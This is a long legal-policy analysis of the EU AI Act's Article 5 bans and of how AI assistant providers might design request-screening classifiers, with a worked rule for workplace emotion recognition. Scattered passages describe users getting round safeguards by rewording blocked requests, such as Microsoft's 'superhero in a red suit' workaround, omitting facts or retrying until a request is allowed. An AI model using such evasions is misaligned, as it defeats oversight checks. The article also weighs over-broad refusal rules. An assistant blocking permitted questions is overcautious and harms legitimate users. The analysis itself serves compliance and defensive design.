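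For a deployer, the only question is purpose. Using a system is unlawful if the deployer does so in order to generate or manipulate the banned material. Recital 12 works through several combinations, and the two tests can give opposite results for the same system:

| Situation | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| A deployer uses a nudification app on a colleague's photograph without her consent | Breaks the ban | Breaks the ban |
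| A deployer gets round an assistant's adequate safeguards to make the same picture | Complies, but must correct the misuse once it is observed or reported | Breaks the ban |
| An advertising agency makes ordinary product pictures with an assistant that lacks the required safeguards | Breaks the ban | Complies |
| An assistant with adequate safeguards produces an intimate image by accident | Complies, but must correct the fault where necessary | Complies |

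Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares that the measure "is not a strict prohibition" and concerns purpose and use, "not the technology itself". Her description fits the deployer's test, but the provider's second test also depends on the technology, including how the system was trained and what its interface lets people do.

The Act excludes purely personal activity, so the ban on use may not cover someone who makes such an image at home. The Commission's view is that criminal activity never counts as purely personal, but this only applies where making the image is a crime. An EU directive that takes full effect in 2027 will require every member state to criminalise producing intimate deepfakes and then making them accessible to the public. In a country that goes no further, someone who makes a deepfake of an adult and keeps it private might break neither the Act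 nor national criminal law. The provider has the same duty whether or not the ban covers the user, so a screen should not exempt consumer accounts.

Points (ba) and (bb) are the only bans in Article 5 that expressly make the lawfulness of supply depend on safeguards. A request screen is only a precaution under the older bans, but under these two, a missing or weak screen can help make an otherwise lawful image tool unlawful. Paragraph 1a also requires more than prevention, so a company that blocks most bad requests but ignores reports of the ones that got through would not meet its requirements.

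Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reads the ban as applying only to the part of a general chatbot that generates the forbidden content. On that reading, a company whose image editor failed the test could switch the editor off and keep the rest of its assistant on the market. Paragraph 1a refers to the "AI system" as a whole, but switching off the editor would remove the foreseeable output either way.

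### Why a classifier cannot verify consent

Consent under point (ba) must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, wording that closely follows data protection law. It must also cover "that generation or manipulation". Posting a holiday photograph is therefore not consent to a nude version of it, and agreeing to a nude photo shoot is not consent to an AI system placing the model in a sexual scene.

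Suppose a user uploads a portrait and writes that it shows his wife, who has agreed to the edit. Even a better classifier could not check this, because the request would look the same if the claim were false. The company could ask for a signed consent form, but the user could forge it. Comparing the portrait with a live selfie might show that the user is the person depicted, but it would not reveal whether someone was pressuring them, and the company would have to process biometric data.

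Consent therefore has to be established outside the request. The European Parliament and Council expect providers of systems intended for intimate material to distribute them in a way that allows the depicted person's consent to be reliably collected and proven, in line with data protection law. Seck and Maier warn that such checks create privacy risks, especially for sex workers and other vulnerable people, who may have good reason not to give an identity document to an image service. Semenzin argues that whoever creates or shares an image should have to show that they had consent, because otherwise victims must prove that they never agreed to an image that is already circulating.

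The simplest policy for a general-purpose assistant is to refuse every request for a realistic intimate image of an identifiable person, whatever the user says about consent. This is stricter than the law because it excludes consenting adults and some medical uses, such as anatomical simulations, which recital 12 leaves outside the ban when the patient explicitly consents. The recital also allows medical professionals to use such systems when a patient cannot consent in exceptional cases, such as emergencies. To serve these users, a company would need a separate product with its own consent procedure.

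### What counts as reasonable and adequate

The drafts that Seck and Maier reviewed in March 2026 would have exempted providers with effective safeguards. Seck and Maier welcomed this as realistic, since no technical measure can fully prevent the generation of such images, but criticised both drafts for saying little about which measures would be sufficient, which left each provider free to interpret "effectiveness" in its own way. They wanted the law to require detailed explanations of how the safeguards work and how effective they should be, so that independent technologists could check the claims.

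The final text only partly meets this criticism. Under recital 12, measures should be reasonable for the specific system, and they are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned output. The assessment includes foreseeable ways of getting round the safeguards without significant technical modification. But neither the recital nor paragraph 1a gives a failure rate or requires providers to publish their evidence. Paragraph 1a is also stricter than the recital, since it requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while the recital accepts a sufficient reduction in its likelihood. A court could give more weight to the article because it is binding, but reading it literally to require perfect prevention would make the reasonableness test largely pointless.

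A smaller provider that copies the largest companies' filters might also struggle to show that they sufficiently reduce the risk, even if they match the state of the art. OpenAI and Google block prompts that ask for a real person naked or in a sexual act, but Köver notes that users can get round these blocks and links to an October 2026 report in which researchers found new models from both companies easy to trick.

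Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of Parliament who worked on the Omnibus, told Soares that platforms would have to implement robust safeguards, "including prompt-level filters". The adopted text is less strict, since recital 12 lists runtime prompt guardrails only as one option. Still, a company that runs an image editor as an online service might find it hard to explain why it left out such a common measure.

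Some of the disagreement is about who should answer for misuse by third parties. In *Addition to the AI Act*, AlgorithmWatch's Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported the ban because such images overwhelmingly affect women and limit their participation in democracy by silencing them, but they wanted lawmakers to draft it so that it would not cover legitimate uses. According to Köver, AlgorithmWatch also warned against making developers of open-source models liable for every conceivable misuse by others. Anyone can download such a model, run it on their own computer and change it. In AlgorithmWatch's view, liability that broad would paralyse free research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it.

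The final text makes some allowance for this. The ban applies only if the system can produce the forbidden output without significant technical modification, and the recital says that corrective measures should take account of how the system was released, including as open source. Köver adds that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result as a new system. It is still unclear what counts as "significant". If a user can disable a filter by changing one setting, an authority might well decide that the original developer should have foreseen this.

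Supporters of a stricter duty argue that the law has to target the technology because users are difficult to police. Euronews (2026) quotes Lagodinsky as saying that "we cannot enforce human behaviour here". A company can change its system once for everybody, whereas a victim has to find and report each picture. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known to host deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with such pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in Parliament. This count includes forum requests and search results that remained after a page had gone. Manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, were still online.

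Shultz and colleagues want regulators to enforce the ban fully and to cover the misuse of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They also propose a "failure to prevent" liability, modelled on British law, for others in the supply chain, such as app stores, payment providers and web hosts. Their findings strengthen the case for acting before an image exists, but are weaker evidence about general-purpose assistants because the audit covered where images and links appeared, not which system made them.

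Seck and Maier point out that prevention is never complete, which makes a duty to guarantee that no such image ever appears hard to defend. Such a duty would effectively ban capable image generators, whereas recital 12 says that the prohibition should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. But the more failures a provider can excuse by calling its measures reasonable, the less the ban adds to voluntary practice. Markéta Gregorová, another member of Parliament who worked on the file, told Soares that the cost to providers would be minimal because most already had such measures. That seems too optimistic if adequate measures must also withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them.

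The Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans on 2 December 2026, the day the bans took effect. Its press release, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, describes the draft as explaining how the bans apply and complementing the 2025 guidelines. Interested parties can comment until 8 January 2027. The text may still change, so a company that designs its safeguards around the draft may have to revise them. The recitals are final but do not settle the threshold.

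### Testing without illegal material

A provider that has to show its safeguards "demonstrably" work needs to test them, but criminal law limits how it can do so for child sexual abuse material. The 2011 directive requires member states to punish acts such as producing and possessing this material "without right". Under Recital 13 of the Omnibus, the ban should not prevent activities such as police work and legitimate red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) to assess whether the system complies with the ban.

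The recital does not permit every company to test, because the exception in point (bb) depends on a defence in national law, and a recital cannot create a defence that a country's criminal code lacks. According to recital 15, the bans also do not prevent prosecution under other laws. The AI Act generally does not cover testing before launch, but Article 2 still requires such testing to comply with other applicable EU law. A company should therefore get legal advice in each country where its testers or stored files are located, and should not rely only on the recital to collect or generate illegal images.

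Much of the testing does not require such images. Testers can disconnect the image generator, send written requests to the classifier, and count how many forbidden requests it would have let through. Screening of uploaded photographs is harder to test, because a realistic set of forbidden uploads would often be illegal to hold. Testers can use lawful pictures to measure how often the screen wrongly blocks harmless uploads, but not how often it would miss illegal ones.

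Tests of the whole system carry the greatest risk, since the system could create the prohibited material if a safeguard fails. For point (ba), a company can reduce this risk by testing with adult volunteers who have explicitly consented to the specific images, or with realistic images of adults who do not exist. It should not use photographs of celebrities or of staff who have not agreed. The passage on red-teaming in recital 13 concerns only child sexual abuse material, so testers who made an intimate image of a real adult without consent could not rely on it. They might argue that their purpose was to test the system and not to obtain the image, but neither paragraph 1a nor the recitals settle whether that would be a defence.

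## Who is responsible when a general-purpose assistant receives such a request

A single request may involve up to three companies: one that trained the model, one that built the assistant on it, and an employer whose staff use the assistant. Each company's duties under Article 5 depend on what it does, regardless of what it calls itself.

### Providers, deployers and private users

A company that builds an assistant on another company's model and offers it under its own brand is normally a provider in law, even if it thinks of itself as a deployer. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, confirms this.

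Article 5 applies to AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface. The company that builds the chatbot adds these components. The company that trained the model has separate duties under the Act, and it becomes a provider under Article 5 when it offers its own assistant.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company also becomes the provider of a new system if it modifies another provider's system, for example with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. The original provider remains responsible for the original system. It is less clear whether a company that changes only the logo becomes a provider. Article 25 makes anyone who puts their name on a high-risk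 system its provider, but for other systems the definition of a provider requires that the company developed the system or had it developed. A company that also wrote the assistant's instructions and chose its tools would find it hard to argue that it did no development.

An employer that buys an assistant for its staff is a deployer. In the European Commission's view, it does not need technical control over the system, as long as it decides how to use the assistant and for what purposes. Employees who follow the employer's instructions are not separate deployers, and the employer remains the deployer if it brings in contractors to operate the system on its behalf. But a client that hires an agency and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer.

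Responsibility is harder to assign when an employee, such as a manager, runs a banned analysis against company policy. The employee is not acting under the employer's instructions, but the employer chose to deploy the assistant and may benefit from the result. An authority might hold either of them responsible.

Someone who uses an assistant for purely personal purposes is neither a provider nor a deployer. The European Commission gives the examples of students who write their homework with AI and people who make deep fakes in a personal capacity and post them on social media.

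In the Commission's view, the Act should not cover a foreign provider that never offered its system in the Union merely because of incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use of the system's output there. The Commission wrote this about the transparency duties in Article 50, but the same rule on territorial scope applies to Article 5.

Online compliance checkers may not help a company work out its role. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) found that 10 of the 12 tools it assessed covered Article 5. Only six covered providers' obligations in Article 16, and only five covered deployers' obligations in Article 26. Both articles concern high-risk systems. A company could therefore find out that its system is risky but not which duties apply to it.

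### What the Commission expects for general-purpose systems

Article 5 does not mention general-purpose systems, but its bans refer to any "AI system" and contain no exception for systems with many purposes. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the Commission's guidelines as extending the bans to general-purpose systems, though "extending" is perhaps too strong given that wording. The Forum also notes that Article 5's wording leaves room to cover the practices of AI agents.

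The guidelines, however, set a standard for providers that is not in the Article. The European Commission says that providers should not supply systems that are "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a banned way. It bases this on the fact that every ban except point (h), on live biometric identification by police, covers supply as well as use. Providers should also build in safeguards, exclude banned practices in their terms of use, and tell deployers what human oversight the system needs. Deployers should not use any system for a banned practice or bypass the provider's safety guardrails.

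How much each party must do depends on which of them is best placed to prevent the harm. The provider of an online assistant controls what happens between the user's message and the model, so it is the natural party to install a technical check. But the employer is more likely to know whose voices are on a recording and why a manager wants them analysed.

The Commission expects less of providers where a ban is tied to a very specific purpose, and it places points (d) to (h) in this group. Providers may have few technical options in these cases and may have to rely mainly on instructions and restrictions on use. In the Commission's example, a general-purpose system can infer emotions, but its provider may not know whether a customer is using it at work or has a medical reason. The provider can exclude the banned use in its terms and explain the limits to deployers. If it learns that a deployer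 is misusing the system, it should take appropriate measures.

A provider may learn this from a report or, if it runs the system on its own platform, from its own checks, such as a request screen. If the screen blocks emotion-recognition requests from the same employer every week, the provider will struggle to claim that it did not know, and it might have to do more than keep refusing them.

The Commission also says that monitoring for misuse should not become general monitoring of deployers' activities. It does not say whether automatically checking every request would count as general monitoring. A check that labels requests without storing anything is easier to defend than one that builds a file on each customer.

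### Four kinds of request

The bans cover systems that do particular things, such as inferring emotions or creating a database of faces. Whether a request is a problem therefore depends on what the user wants the assistant to do. A request that only mentions a banned practice may have nothing to do with carrying it out.

A user may ask what social scoring is, how emotion recognition works or which uses the law forbids. Explaining a practice does not score anyone or infer anything about them, and Article 5 appears to contain no wording that would cover it. The position changes if the user adds data, for example by asking for an explanation of social scoring "using these twelve tenants", because the answer would then contain actual scores.

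**A user may ask for help to build a tool**, such as code, a design or a list of features for a system that would later carry out a prohibited practice. Writing the code generally does not count as using the assistant for the practice, since the assistant itself does not score or identify anybody. The finished tool may be a different AI system, and the user may become its provider. The Act's exclusion for development may also protect the user until the tool is placed on the market or put into service.

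One counter-argument is that the European Commission reads "use" broadly enough to include integrating a system into a more complex one. If the finished tool sends each employee's video to the assistant for analysis, the assistant is part of the practice whenever the tool runs. This differs from helping to write the tool, but an agent that both writes the code and runs it has done more than build the tool.

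The clearest case of use is when a user supplies data and the assistant itself makes the inference. For example, the user might upload photographs and ask which of the people are gay, or supply personal profiles and ask who is likely to commit a crime. The deployer then breaks the ban if the remaining conditions are met.

Lawyers could disagree about when the breach occurs. The ban on inferring emotions does not require anyone to act on the result. The ban on social scoring requires a score "leading to" unfavourable treatment, which has not yet happened when a landlord asks for the score. On a strict reading, the breach would occur only when the landlord rejects a tenant. On a broader reading, the request would already be part of a banned use if the landlord planned to reject the lowest scorers. Point (h) requires identification in real time, so uploading an old photograph is not enough,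 but an agent connected to a police camera could meet that condition.

A sales manager might ask an assistant for a telephone script that frightens confused elderly customers into buying something they cannot afford. Article 5(1)(a) and (b) cover an AI system that "deploys" manipulative techniques or "exploits" vulnerabilities. On a narrow reading, the assistant only writes the script, and the person who reads it to the customer does the manipulating. On a broad reading, the manager is using an AI system to produce the manipulation, regardless of who delivers it.

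The guidelines offer some support for the broad reading. A person usually decides where to publish a deep fake, but the European Commission says that leaving one unlabelled may still amount to a deceptive technique under point (a). The argument for a breach gets stronger as the person does less. If the manager has the assistant adapt the script to each customer and make the calls itself, the system deploys the technique even on the narrow reading.

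With most other bans, requests for content are further from the banned practice. For example, an assistant that drafts a letter telling a tenant about a low score did not produce the score. Requests for intimate images or child sexual abuse material are different because generating the content is itself the banned practice.

### A manager uploads call recordings

Suppose a call centre manager uploads twenty recordings to an assistant the employer has bought and asks which employees sound disengaged. The employer is the deployer, and the company that supplies the assistant is the provider. The relevant ban is Article 5(1)(f), which covers inferring emotions at work.

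"Disengaged" is not among the emotions listed in recital 18, but the list is not exhaustive. The European Commission treats the ban as covering systems that measure employees' boredom, assess their motivation, or infer students' interest and attention. Disengagement is very close to these. If the manager had asked who sounded tired, the ban would probably not apply, because fatigue is a physical state.

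The medical and safety exception does not apply, since the manager has given no medical or safety reason. The allowance for personal training does not apply either, because the results would go to a manager who could use them to judge staff.

The harder issue is the Commission's condition that the inference be based on biometric data, which can include characteristics of a voice. An assistant that analyses the sound directly probably meets this condition. But some assistants convert speech into text and pass only the transcript to the main model. On the Commission's reading, an inference from the transcript would fall outside the ban, even though the manager typed the same question and received the same ranking. The manager may be unable to tell which method the assistant used. The word "sound" in the request suggests that tone of voice matters, but it does not show whether the system analysed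 it.

If the assistant analysed the voices, the employer has probably broken Article 5, whatever the supplier's terms say. The supplier is less likely to be responsible if it sold a general assistant, excluded workplace emotion recognition in its terms and did not know about the misuse. It is more likely to be responsible if it advertised the assistant to call centres as a way to find bored staff.

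Analysing only the transcripts could still have legal consequences. Using AI to evaluate workers can be high-risk, and under Article 25 a deployer takes on a provider's obligations if it changes a general-purpose system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeats this rule but leaves the details to separate guidelines that are still being prepared. It is therefore uncertain whether a single question from a manager changes a system's intended purpose, or whether that requires regular use, such as producing a monthly ranking.

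### A developer asks for code to collect faces

A developer asks an assistant for a program that collects pictures of faces from across the web and stores them in a database for facial recognition. The purpose matches point (e), on untargeted scraping, and the developer has not limited the search to particular people. However, the developer is asking for a tool, and the assistant has collected no faces when it returns the code.

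Whether running the program would break the ban depends partly on how it works. The ban does not cover scraping without AI, and a simple script that downloads every picture from a list of pages may not be an AI system. A program that uses a trained detector to find and keep pictures with faces is probably an AI system, and it closely resembles the Commission's example of a banned scraper.

Point (e) requires an AI system that creates or expands the database. An assistant that only writes the script does neither, so its having written the code is a weak argument that AI is involved in either case. The argument is much stronger if the assistant is an agent with web access and the developer tells it to run the program. The agent would then be searching for the faces and filling the database, and the developer's employer would be using an AI system for the banned practice.

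If the developer runs the program without the agent, the employer may become the provider of a new AI system by putting the program into service for its own use. The company behind the assistant does not become the provider of everything its customers write. A hobbyist might also become a provider, because the exclusion for personal activity covers only the obligations of deployers, though legislators probably did not have home programmers in mind.

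The result would change if the search were targeted. According to the Commission, a tool that searches online for matches to a single photograph counts as targeted. If a tool combines targeted and untargeted searches, the untargeted part remains banned.

A company that offers an assistant may therefore refuse, as a precaution, to write the developer's code, and has good reason to, because the scraping would probably be unlawful under data protection law anyway. But not every answer containing scraping code breaks Article 5.

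### A student asks how social scoring works

An assistant can answer a student who asks how social scoring works. Explaining how a scheme collects data, calculates a score and attaches rewards or penalties to it does not evaluate a real person, so blocking the question would be a mistake.

The student is probably a private user, but the answer would be just as lawful if a bank's compliance officer asked the question at work. A company therefore does not need to verify that the user is a student before allowing the request.

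Suppose the student then pastes in a class group chat and asks for a reliability score for each classmate. This is a request to carry out an evaluation, but the exclusion for personal activity may cover the student, and curiosity alone does not lead to unfavourable treatment. A teacher could make the same request in almost identical words to decide who can go on a school trip. The school would then be a deployer, and the scores would have consequences. Conduct in a private chat might also count as data from an unrelated context.

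### Whether the law requires screening

The argument that providers must screen requests begins with Article 5's ban on placing certain systems on the market. Because this ban applies to suppliers, a provider cannot leave all responsibility to its customers. If the European Commission is right that providers should not supply systems reasonably likely to be misused for a banned practice, a capable assistant without safeguards may be unlawful. Screening requests is an obvious safeguard for a company that already receives every request on its own servers.

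Some bans can apply whatever the provider or deployer intended or knew, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. Harmful manipulation is the clearest example, and there the Commission treats a lack of preventive measures as part of the case against a provider. The firm advises both providers and deployers to monitor the likely uses of their systems and to consider contractual or technical guardrails.

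Supporters of a duty can also argue that terms of use are too weak on their own. In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the European Commission says that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms if its marketing promotes them. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The draft does not apply this approach to Article 5, but an authority might find it hard to accept a weaker standard for practices that the Act bans.

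The opposing argument is that none of this creates a legal duty to install a screen. No article mentions one, the guidelines are not binding, and the Commission wants the bans read narrowly. For the bans with a specific purpose, the Commission accepts that a provider's measures may consist mostly of instructions and restrictions. A provider could also choose other safeguards, such as training the model to refuse.

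Under Article 3, the provider's own materials determine a system's intended purpose. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, writes about high-risk classification that the user of a multi-purpose assistant determines its specific use and therefore defines its "intended purpose". If the same were true under Article 5, a provider could say that the banned purpose was never its own. A provider does not need this argument if its materials describe a general assistant and exclude banned practices, and it should not be able to rely on the argument if its materials promote them.

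In Osborne Clarke's text of points (d) to (g), the phrase "for this specific purpose" follows "putting into service" and does not clearly limit "placing on the market". A provider might therefore break these bans by marketing a system that is capable of the banned practice, whatever the system's purpose. The European Commission reads point (e) more narrowly. It says the ban covers tools supplied specifically for untargeted scraping, not every scraping tool that could help to build a facial recognition database.

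On emotion recognition, however, a footnote in the guidelines suggests that a system's capability may be enough for the prohibition to apply when a provider places it on the market. Taken literally, this could make it unlawful to sell any assistant that can judge tone of voice. That reading conflicts with the Commission's example of a general-purpose system whose provider excludes workplace use in its terms. The example is the better guide because, unlike the footnote, it deals directly with general-purpose systems.

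The 2026 amendments can also support either side. Legislators added a safeguards test for intimate images and child sexual abuse material but left the eight older bans unchanged, which suggests that those bans contain no such test. Yet the new test is worded as a limit on liability, since supply is "only prohibited" if the stated conditions are met. It would go too far to infer that providers have no such protection under the older bans and so face stricter liability. That reading would make almost any capable assistant unlawful, however good its safeguards, and nothing in the guidelines suggests that the Commission wants this result.

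The better view is that Article 5 does not impose a general duty to screen requests, but that the case for screening is much stronger under some bans than others:

| Ban | Provider of a general-purpose assistant | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| (a), (b) Manipulation and exploitation | Harmful effects can be enough for a breach, so a lack of safeguards counts against the provider. A screen is one possible safeguard. | Can break the ban without intending harm |
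| (ba), (bb) Intimate images and child sexual abuse material | Needs adequate safeguards if the output is foreseeable and reproducible. A screen is one possible safeguard. | Breaks the ban only by using the assistant for this purpose |
| (c) Social scoring | The Article does not mention safeguards, but the Commission expects them where feasible and proportionate. | Breaks the ban if the score leads to the kinds of treatment listed |
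| (d) to (g) Crime prediction, face scraping, emotions and sensitive traits | The Commission relies mainly on terms of use, instructions and action against known misuse. | Breaks the ban by using the assistant for the practice, whatever the provider's terms |
| (h) Live identification by police | The ban does not cover supply. | Applies to police and those acting for them |

Screening requests is easiest to justify as a legal safeguard when the assistant edits photographs. Under points (a) and (b), the main danger is often what the assistant says to its user, and checking incoming requests may do little to prevent that. For the remaining bans, screening by the provider is a precaution that goes beyond what the wording of Article 5 clearly requires.

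Deployers have even less of a duty to screen. An employer must not use an assistant for a banned practice, but it can try to prevent this through staff training, limited access or a written policy instead of screening. Screening may still be worthwhile for a large employer, because the employer is normally responsible for what its staff do with the assistant under its authority. An employer that switched off its supplier's screen, or taught staff how to reword blocked requests, would go against the Commission's guidelines, but it would break Article 5 only if someone then used the assistant for a banned practice.

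## Turning the prohibitions into screening rules

Pasting Article 5 into a classifier's instructions is unlikely to work well for screening requests, because many of the Article's conditions concern facts outside the conversation, such as what a landlord will later do with a score.

Ready-made safety filters are a poor substitute for written rules. *OmniCompliance-100K* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) collected about 106,000 real cases under 74 laws and policies and used language models to label each one "permitted" or "prohibited". Two safety classifiers, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, scored 38% and 28% on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each label equal weight. General models did much better overall, but the four that the study compared on each chapter of the AI Act all did poorly on prohibited practices, where the best scored below 80%. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so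 current ones may do better.

### Which prohibitions a request can reveal

Some prohibited practices begin with a request that makes the purpose fairly clear, but others involve no such request, and no screening rule can catch those, however it is worded.

| Prohibition | Does a request reveal it? | What the request may show | What often stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| (c) Social scoring | Often | Records about people and a request to score them | How the user will treat people with low scores |
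| (d) Crime prediction | Often | A personal profile and a question about future offences | Whether facts already link the person to a crime |
| (e) Face scraping | Often | A plan to collect faces from across the web | Whether the collection will serve facial recognition |
| (f) Emotions at work and in education | Often | A recording and a question about someone's mood | Whether the speakers are staff, customers or friends |
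| (g) Biometric categorisation | Often | A photograph and a question about religion or politics | Whether the model would rely on the face or on a necklace |
| (ba) Intimate images | Often | A picture or a name, and the edit the user wants | Whether the person consented |
| (bb) Child sexual abuse material | Often | A description of the image | The person's age, if the user leaves it out |
| (h) Live identification by police | Rarely | An instruction to an agent to watch a camera feed | Whether a judge has authorised the search |
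| (a), (b) Manipulation and exploitation | Hardly ever | A request for help with deceiving someone | What the assistant itself will say, and its effect |

"Often" means only that such a request usually shows what the user wants. It may still leave several legal conditions open.

Live identification seldom appears in user requests because it runs continuously, without anyone typing a message for each face. In one of the Bundesnetzagentur's examples, police install mobile cameras with facial recognition in a shopping mall to find wanted people. A request screen might catch an officer telling an AI agent to monitor the cameras, but a provider can prevent this more reliably by not connecting its assistant to live cameras.

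With manipulation, a screen can catch only users who openly ask for help with manipulating someone else.

### A worked rule for emotions at work and in education

Experiments on content moderation suggest that a classifier should check the exceptions before looking for a violation. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) had models enforce written policies on hate speech, offensive posts and unfair contract terms. They then added a short list of rules learned from 240 to 480 labelled examples. Each rule stated when not to apply it, and the model had to check exceptions first. Macro-F1 rose by 4.2 to 11.1 points, and false alarms on sensitive subgroups, such as posts about minorities, fell by up to 24.1 percentage points.

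None of these tests involved the AI Act, but point (f) is a similar problem because so many lawful requests resemble the banned ones. A rule for it could have the classifier answer five questions in this order:

1. **Does the user want the assistant to assess real people?** If not, pass the request. This lets through explanations, legal questions and fiction. Requests for code need a separate rule, because building a tool is different from using one.
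2. **Does the user want to know about an emotion?** Boredom, motivation and an "angry attitude" count. Pass questions about physical states, such as tiredness, and plain observations, such as how often a presenter smiled.
3. **Are these people at work or in education?** Job applicants, contractors, volunteers and staff on probation count, as do students of any age. Pass the request if they are customers or friends.
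4. **Would the answer rely on a face, voice, posture, movement or typing rhythm?** Pass the request if the model would use only the content of written text.
5. **Does the request suggest a medical or safety reason, or personal training?** If so, send it for review. If not, block it.

To block a request, the classifier needs to establish that the user wants an assessment of real people's emotions, that those people are at work or in education, and that the assessment would rely on biometric data. It can take these facts from the message, the attachments, the earlier conversation or the account's settings.

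Requests that cite a medical or safety reason go to review because a user can easily invent one. The European Commission expects such uses to be strictly necessary, limited in time and scale, and backed by safeguards such as a written expert opinion. A chat message can't establish any of that. A reviewer would probably approve few of these requests, though help for an autistic employee may well qualify. The company could approve the use in advance for customers who regularly need it.

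The rule also needs to specify whether it covers intentions. The sixth post in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* series argues that the ban seems to cover only emotions. It gives the example of a system that detects from facial expressions that an employee intends to resign. The European Commission and the Dutch data protection authority both read the ban as covering intentions too. The cautious choice is to block such requests and record that the law is unsettled.

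Examples make the rule easier to apply. Each near miss below resembles the request beside it but should pass:

| Block | Near miss: pass | Deciding difference |
|---|---|---|
| "Listen to these support calls. Which of our agents sound fed up?" | "Listen to these support calls. Which callers sound fed up?" | The callers are customers. |
| "Watch this job interview and tell me how nervous the candidate was." | "Can we legally use AI to tell how nervous a candidate was?" | The user asks about the law, and the assistant assesses nobody. |
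| "Here is the webcam video of my class. Which pupils lost interest?" | "Here is the webcam video of the exam. Which students kept looking away from the screen?" | The direction of someone's gaze is not an emotion. |
| "Look at the faces in our team call. Who resents the new rota?" | "Read the comments in our staff survey. Who resents the new rota?" | The assistant has only written text. |
| "Does our new driver look happy in this cab footage?" | "Does our new driver look sleepy in this cab footage?" | Sleepiness is a physical state. |

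"Pass" means only that this rule does not block the request. Other laws may still apply, and the company may have its own reasons to refuse.

### When a deciding fact is missing

A user might upload a recording and ask "Who sounds angry here?" without saying who the speakers are. The classifier should block the request if they are employees and pass it if they are customers, but it should not guess which they are.

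*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* found a similar weakness in online tools, whose reports often failed to distinguish missing facts from legal uncertainty. It recommends that a report state the current conclusion, name the unresolved fact and explain how that fact would change the conclusion. A classifier could do the same by returning "review: block if the speakers are staff or students, otherwise pass". The software could then ask the user who the speakers are.

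The software should give the classifier the relevant facts it can supply itself, such as whether the main model will receive the audio or only a transcript, and whether the account's settings show that the customer is a school.

Asking users questions makes the rule easier to get around. The compliance-checker study warns that users may omit facts, choose ambiguous descriptions or keep asking until they get a favourable answer. The classifier therefore needs access to the user's earlier messages. A manager who first wrote "my team" should not get the request allowed by calling the same speakers customers two messages later.

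If the fact is still missing, the company needs a default. On a public chatbot, it makes sense to allow a recording with no sign of work or school, since it could just as well be a family video. In a product sold to personnel departments, the speakers are probably employees or applicants, so the default should be to block the recording.

### Why keywords from Article 5 make poor rules

None of the five requests that should be blocked contains the word "emotion", "infer" or "biometric", but a compliance officer asking what the ban means may well use all three. A filter based on the Article's vocabulary would therefore block the officer's question and allow the managers' requests.

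Users can also reword a request without changing its purpose. Because Microsoft's assistant Copilot refuses to draw Spider-Man, the company advises its own staff to ask for "a superhero in a red suit" instead, which it says will produce a similar result. A manager can just as easily disguise a question about employees' emotions.

Using a language model as the classifier does not automatically solve this. According to Badhe and Tiwari, a model given only a general policy often falls back on keyword associations from its training. The EU's 24 official languages add to the difficulty. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) lists weaker performance on non-English text among the reasons platforms do not yet widely let such models moderate on their own. The examples in the rules should therefore include ordinary phrasing in every language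 the company supports.

### Narrow and broad rules

The five-question rule is narrow because it follows the legal conditions. A broad rule would block the whole subject, for example by refusing every request that mentions the feelings of employees or students.

Microsoft applies something close to a broad rule to Copilot in Teams, its video-meeting software. It began with an optional setting that made Copilot decline questions about emotions, behaviour or judgements, which was off by default according to Microsoft's technical documentation. Office 365 IT Pros' *Blocking Microsoft 365 Copilot Making Inferences in Teams Meetings* (2024) gives two examples of blocked questions: whether someone's contributions to the meeting suggested they were happy, and who had made the most positive contribution. Office 365 IT Pros' *Teams Suppresses Sentiments in Meeting Chats* (2026) reports that Microsoft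 extended the restriction to everyone in March 2026.

This goes further than point (f). Judging who contributed most does not have to involve inferring emotions, and the European Commission considers that the ban does not cover inferences from words alone. Office 365 IT Pros attributes the change to Microsoft's own principles for responsible AI, which would make it a company policy rather than a legal requirement.

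A broad rule depends less than a narrow one on facts that are unavailable to the classifier, so users gain less by leaving them out. It is easier for staff to understand and explain. It would also protect the company if the Court of Justice decided that point (f) covers written text after all. In a meeting tool, where most of the people discussed are colleagues, the rule may block relatively few legitimate requests.

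On a general-purpose assistant, a broad rule would stop many people who have good reasons to discuss a banned practice:

- a compliance officer who is checking whether a supplier's call-monitoring software is legal
- a journalist who is investigating a warehouse that films its workers' faces
- a teacher who is preparing a lesson on social scoring
- a researcher who is studying whether emotion recognition misreads older people
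- a victim who wants to complain about monitoring at work or have a fake nude taken down

Some of these people help to expose breaches of Article 5, so refusing them could make the bans less effective.

Broad wording can also push honest users into answering falsely. The compliance-checker study describes a questionnaire that classified a system as prohibited as soon as the user selected "real-time biometric identification". To continue, users with a lawful system effectively had to claim that none of the listed practices applied. Another tool avoided this by asking about remote identification "in public places for law enforcement". Users of an assistant might likewise learn to disguise lawful questions, which would make their requests harder to classify.

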